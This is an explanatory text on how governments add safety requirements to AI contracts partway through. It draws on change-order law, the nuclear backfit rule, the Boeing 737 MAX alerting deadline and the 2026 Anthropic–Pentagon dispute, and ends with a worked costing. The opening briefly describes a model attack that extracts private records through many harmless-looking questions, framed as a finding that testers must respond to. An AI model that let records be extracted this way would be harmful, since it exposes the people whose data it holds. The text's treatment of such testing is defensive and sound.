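Testers sometimes find a danger that no requirement covers. Suppose it is month 14 of the $100 million agreement with five gates, and the developer is partway through post-training. Researchers elsewhere show that people can extract private records from similar models by asking a long series of harmless-looking questions. The agreement has no test for this attack, and officials want to add one. They should take six steps, in this order:

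1. Establish what has been learned. The outside assessor tries the attack on the latest saved copy of the model, because it may not work there.
2. Decide whether the finding justifies a change. Officials compare the likely harm with the cost of acting, and write down their reasons before they announce anything.
3. Choose which systems the change covers: this model, later versions only, or every model the agency uses.
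4. Price it. The developer estimates the cost of redesign, discarded work, repeated tests and waiting, starting from any figures it quoted before award.
5. Set a transition period. The developer gets a date for complying, and officials decide what the system may do until then.
6. Record who accepts the remaining risk. A named official signs for the danger that remains until the developer complies, and the acceptance has an expiry date.

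Officials who announce a decision before the second step will be tempted to look only for evidence that supports it.

During the first step, officials should also check whether the requirement is new. If the agreement already forbids the model to disclose private records, the attack may show that the developer has not met an existing requirement. The government would then have a good argument that the developer must pay for the repair, even if the government pays for the extra test.

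### Change orders and price adjustment

The standard changes clause in US fixed-price contracts lets the government's contracting officer alter the work by written order without the contractor's consent, as long as the change stays within the contract's general scope. The contractor normally has 30 days to ask for more money or time, and must carry out the changed work even while the two sides argue about the price.

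The government owes the contractor an "equitable adjustment", which is roughly the extra cost that the change reasonably causes, plus profit on that cost. Suppose a developer bid $4 million for safety tests that would have cost $6 million, and a change order raises the cost to $9 million. The adjustment is $3 million plus profit. The developer still bears the original $2 million shortfall, so it can't use the change to recover losses from a low bid. Basing the adjustment on cost also limits the developer's ability to demand a higher price because the government already depends on it. If a change removes work, the same rule reduces the contract price.

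Officials can also change a contract by accident. If a programme manager insists on tests that the contract doesn't require, the developer may later claim payment as though the contracting officer had ordered them. Staff who work with the developer every day therefore need to know that only the contracting officer can add a requirement.

An order that would turn the job into a different one falls outside the clause, and the contractor can treat it as a breach. The government can probably use the clause to require another test of the benefits office's assistant, but probably not to make the developer pretrain a new base model, unless the contract was for training one.

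Agencies have less power when they buy commercial products. Under the standard commercial terms, both sides must agree in writing to any change, so an agency can't order a company to alter an existing AI model.

An other transaction agreement has no standard changes clause, so the government's power to order changes depends on what the two sides wrote. If they wrote nothing about changes, officials need the developer's consent to every new requirement. The agreement should state who may order a change, how large it can be, how the parties will calculate the price, and whether work continues while they disagree.

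### The nuclear backfit test

Contract terms determine who pays for a change, but not whether it is worth making. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal test for that in 10 CFR 50.109. The rule covers "backfits," which are changes to a plant, or to the way its owner designs, builds or runs it, that result from a new or altered requirement.

The commission may normally impose a backfit only if the change would substantially increase overall protection of the public or of national security, and only if that increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. Its analysis must consider the cost of shutting the plant while workers install the equipment, the radiation dose to those workers, and whether the extra complexity could make the plant less safe.

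The commission does not have to justify the cost in three situations:

- The plant does not comply with its licence, the commission's existing rules or its owner's written commitments.
- The change is necessary for adequate protection, the minimum level of safety that the law demands.
- The commission is defining or raising that minimum level.

A federal court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it could have let the commission weigh costs when deciding what protection was adequate. The commission removed that possibility and reissued the rule the next year.

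After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the commission used both routes. In 2012 it ordered plants to obtain backup equipment for cooling reactors, and some older types of plant to install reliable vents. It classed these changes as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not weigh their costs. Its staff then proposed adding filters to the vents to trap radioactive material. The staff conceded that the quantified benefits alone did not justify the cost, but argued that the filters were justified when they considered benefits they could not quantify. In 2013 the commissioners declined to order the filters and required stronger vents instead.

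The case for such a test is that a regulator doesn't pay for the requirements it imposes. Without some constraint, it could add dozens of small ones, each sensible on its own, and the owner would never know when a plant was finished. A written analysis also gives outsiders something to challenge.

Critics object that the cost-benefit test protects old designs. A safeguard may pass the test on a new plant but fail on an old one, because installing it there costs more and the plant has fewer years left to benefit. Suppose a device costs $20 million and halves the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Over 60 years it prevents $30 million of expected harm, so it passes. On a plant with 20 years left, it prevents only $10 million and fails. People who live near the old plant then face twice the yearly risk of people near a new plant with the device. Owners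 also have a reason to keep using an exempt design instead of replacing it.

An AI version of the test might do less harm in this respect, because companies usually replace models within a few years. But it would need to prevent a developer from keeping an old exemption by calling each new model an update. An agency that copies the rule should check its current wording. In July 2026 the commission proposed rewriting core pieces of Part 50, where the test appears. Its chairman aimed to have the commissioners review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

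### The Boeing 737 MAX deadline

Aviation regulators face a similar problem because a manufacturer can keep developing an old aircraft design for decades. Regulators first approved Boeing's 737 in 1967, and its newest versions still had an older crew-alerting system with separate lights and alarms. During the two 737 MAX crashes, pilots had to deal with several alarms at once.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), after two years, from certifying any airliner without a modern alerting system that ranks warnings and helps the crew respond. Boeing had expected to get its last two 737 MAX models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, certified before then, but both were late. The company argued that giving them a different cockpit could confuse pilots who also flew other 737s. Its chief executive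 said it might cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of people who died in the 737 MAX crashes opposed any extension.

In December 2022, days before the deadline, Congress exempted the two models. In return, it required two safety improvements across the whole MAX family. One helps the aircraft handle false readings of the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, the kind of error that set off the software in both crashes. The other lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

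The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring updates to the flight-control software and crew alerts, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system (FAA, 2026). It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October. Boeing called the MAX 10 the first commercial aircraft certified "to the full extent" of the 2020 act, but this is true only of the act as Congress amended it.

Most of the delay had causes other than the alerting rule. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA certifie le Boeing 737-10* (2026) puts the MAX 10 six years behind schedule and lists causes including the crashes, the grounding of the fleet, stricter checks, an overheating risk around the engines and a late software fault.

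The deadlines for the improvements run from the certification of the MAX 10. New 737s must have them from October 2027 and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026.

| Approach | How Congress used it | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | No certification after December 2022 without modern alerting | Boeing had two years to comply or finish | When Boeing missed it, Congress had to block both models or give way |
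| Exemption | The MAX 7 and MAX 10 could keep the older alerting system | Airlines kept a common cockpit, and Boeing avoided a redesign | The older system will remain in use for decades |
| Retrofit | Both improvements must go into new and existing MAX aircraft | It protects passengers on aircraft already in service | It is narrower than a full alerting system, and slow |

The exemption with a retrofit may well have been better than the original law. The 2020 deadline would have changed two models and left every MAX already flying as it was. But Congress made a mistake by tying the retrofit to the MAX 10's certification. Each delay to that aircraft also delayed the retrofit of all the others, so airlines may operate unmodified aircraft until more than ten years after the second crash. A government that sets a transition period should end it on a fixed date, or earlier if a specified event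 happens first.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Boeing wanted relief from a safety requirement, and the government decided how much to give. In the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions and Anthropic wanted to keep the existing ones.

Anthropic received its agreement in July 2025. Its usage policy for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the policy always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits were written terms that Anthropic could not monitor, because it could not see what the Pentagon did with the model. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months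 of vetting.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Anthropic's Claude model on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all of its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand beyond GenAI.mil by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services.

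On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its models without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth signed a formal designation on 3 March, and the department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

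The Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a replacement deal within hours of the break. It had agreed to "all lawful purposes" use but kept control of its own filters. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns.

#### Each side's case

The Pentagon argued that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. It also feared depending on a company that might change how its model behaved. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, supported the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, wrote that a supplier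 creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought that surveillance laws did not account for what AI makes possible. The company could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the operation in question. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

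Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier, but they went to court over the penalty. Anthropic submitted evidence that the government's actions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the agreement's $200 million ceiling. This was hold-up by the customer, which used powers outside the contract to pressure the supplier.

#### The court rulings

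The department had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March 2026 and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law before her covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. She also noted that the record did not show what milder measures the department had considered. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

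The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains restrictions into the model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges answered the point about delivered models by saying that the department cannot use AI "trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train each one. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential term, not because of the company's opinions.

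Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covers deceptive acts, not open enforcement of a usage limit. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation.

The September ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November, but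 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the court's record makes a rehearing likely.

The majority raises a serious concern for any buyer about new versions, but the department tests each new Claude model before approving it for use. An agreement could have removed much of the risk by requiring notice of new refusals and letting the department keep the old version while it looked for another supplier.

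Either side can reopen terms that both accepted at the start. A developer that wants a safety limit to last should have the contract state that neither side can change it alone. The contract should also set out what happens if they can't agree, such as six months of continued service and help with the move to a new supplier. These terms probably could not stop a secretary from using powers that Congress has granted, but they would give both sides an orderly way to part.

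### Pricing a new test in month 14

Officials in the $100 million agreement have three ways to introduce their test for the record-extraction attack. All the figures are invented.

Under a retrofit, the model must pass the test before gate 3 opens, which delays that gate and everything after it by two months. If officials apply the test only to the next version, due in month 36, the current model launches on time and unchanged. With a temporary limit on use, the model also launches on time, but it cannot open anyone's records until it passes in month 30. Until then, agency staff handle requests that require opening records.

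| Cost in $ million | Retrofit | Next version only | Temporary limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and running the test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra training | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Repeating earlier tests | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two months' delay | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agency staff for six months | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 8 |

Applying the test only to the next version looks cheapest, but it leaves the public exposed for the 12 months from wide use in month 24 to month 36. Let e be the expected harm in each of those months, in millions of dollars: the chance that the weakness is real, multiplied by the monthly harm if it is. Suppose that the temporary limit removes 90% of the harm, because the model may have memorised a few records in training. Ignoring the small pilot before month 24, the full costs are:

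- retrofit: 11;
- next version only: 2 + 12e;
- temporary limit: 8 + 0.6e.

Waiting for the next version is cheapest if e is below about $0.53 million a month, the temporary limit is cheapest if e is between that and $5 million, and the retrofit is cheapest if e is higher. If officials see a 10% chance that the weakness is real, these thresholds correspond to harm of about $5.3 million and $50 million a month. Because the middle range is wide, officials can choose the temporary limit without a precise estimate of the danger.

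If the requirement is new, the government pays the developer's extra costs, plus profit under a standard change order. If the agreement already forbade disclosure, the developer might have to pay for everything except the $1 million test. A retrofit would then cost it $10 million, more than the $8 million profit it expected from the whole agreement, so it would have a strong reason to contest the claim. Under the temporary limit, it would pay only $4 million, for the training and repeated tests, and would probably settle sooner.

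The certifying official would then accept the remaining tenth of the risk in writing until month 30. If the model has not passed by then, the limit should stay in place automatically, and the developer should start paying the $0.5 million a month that the agency spends on extra staff. Otherwise the developer could save money by delaying the repair, and the official would face pressure to lift the limit before the repair is made.
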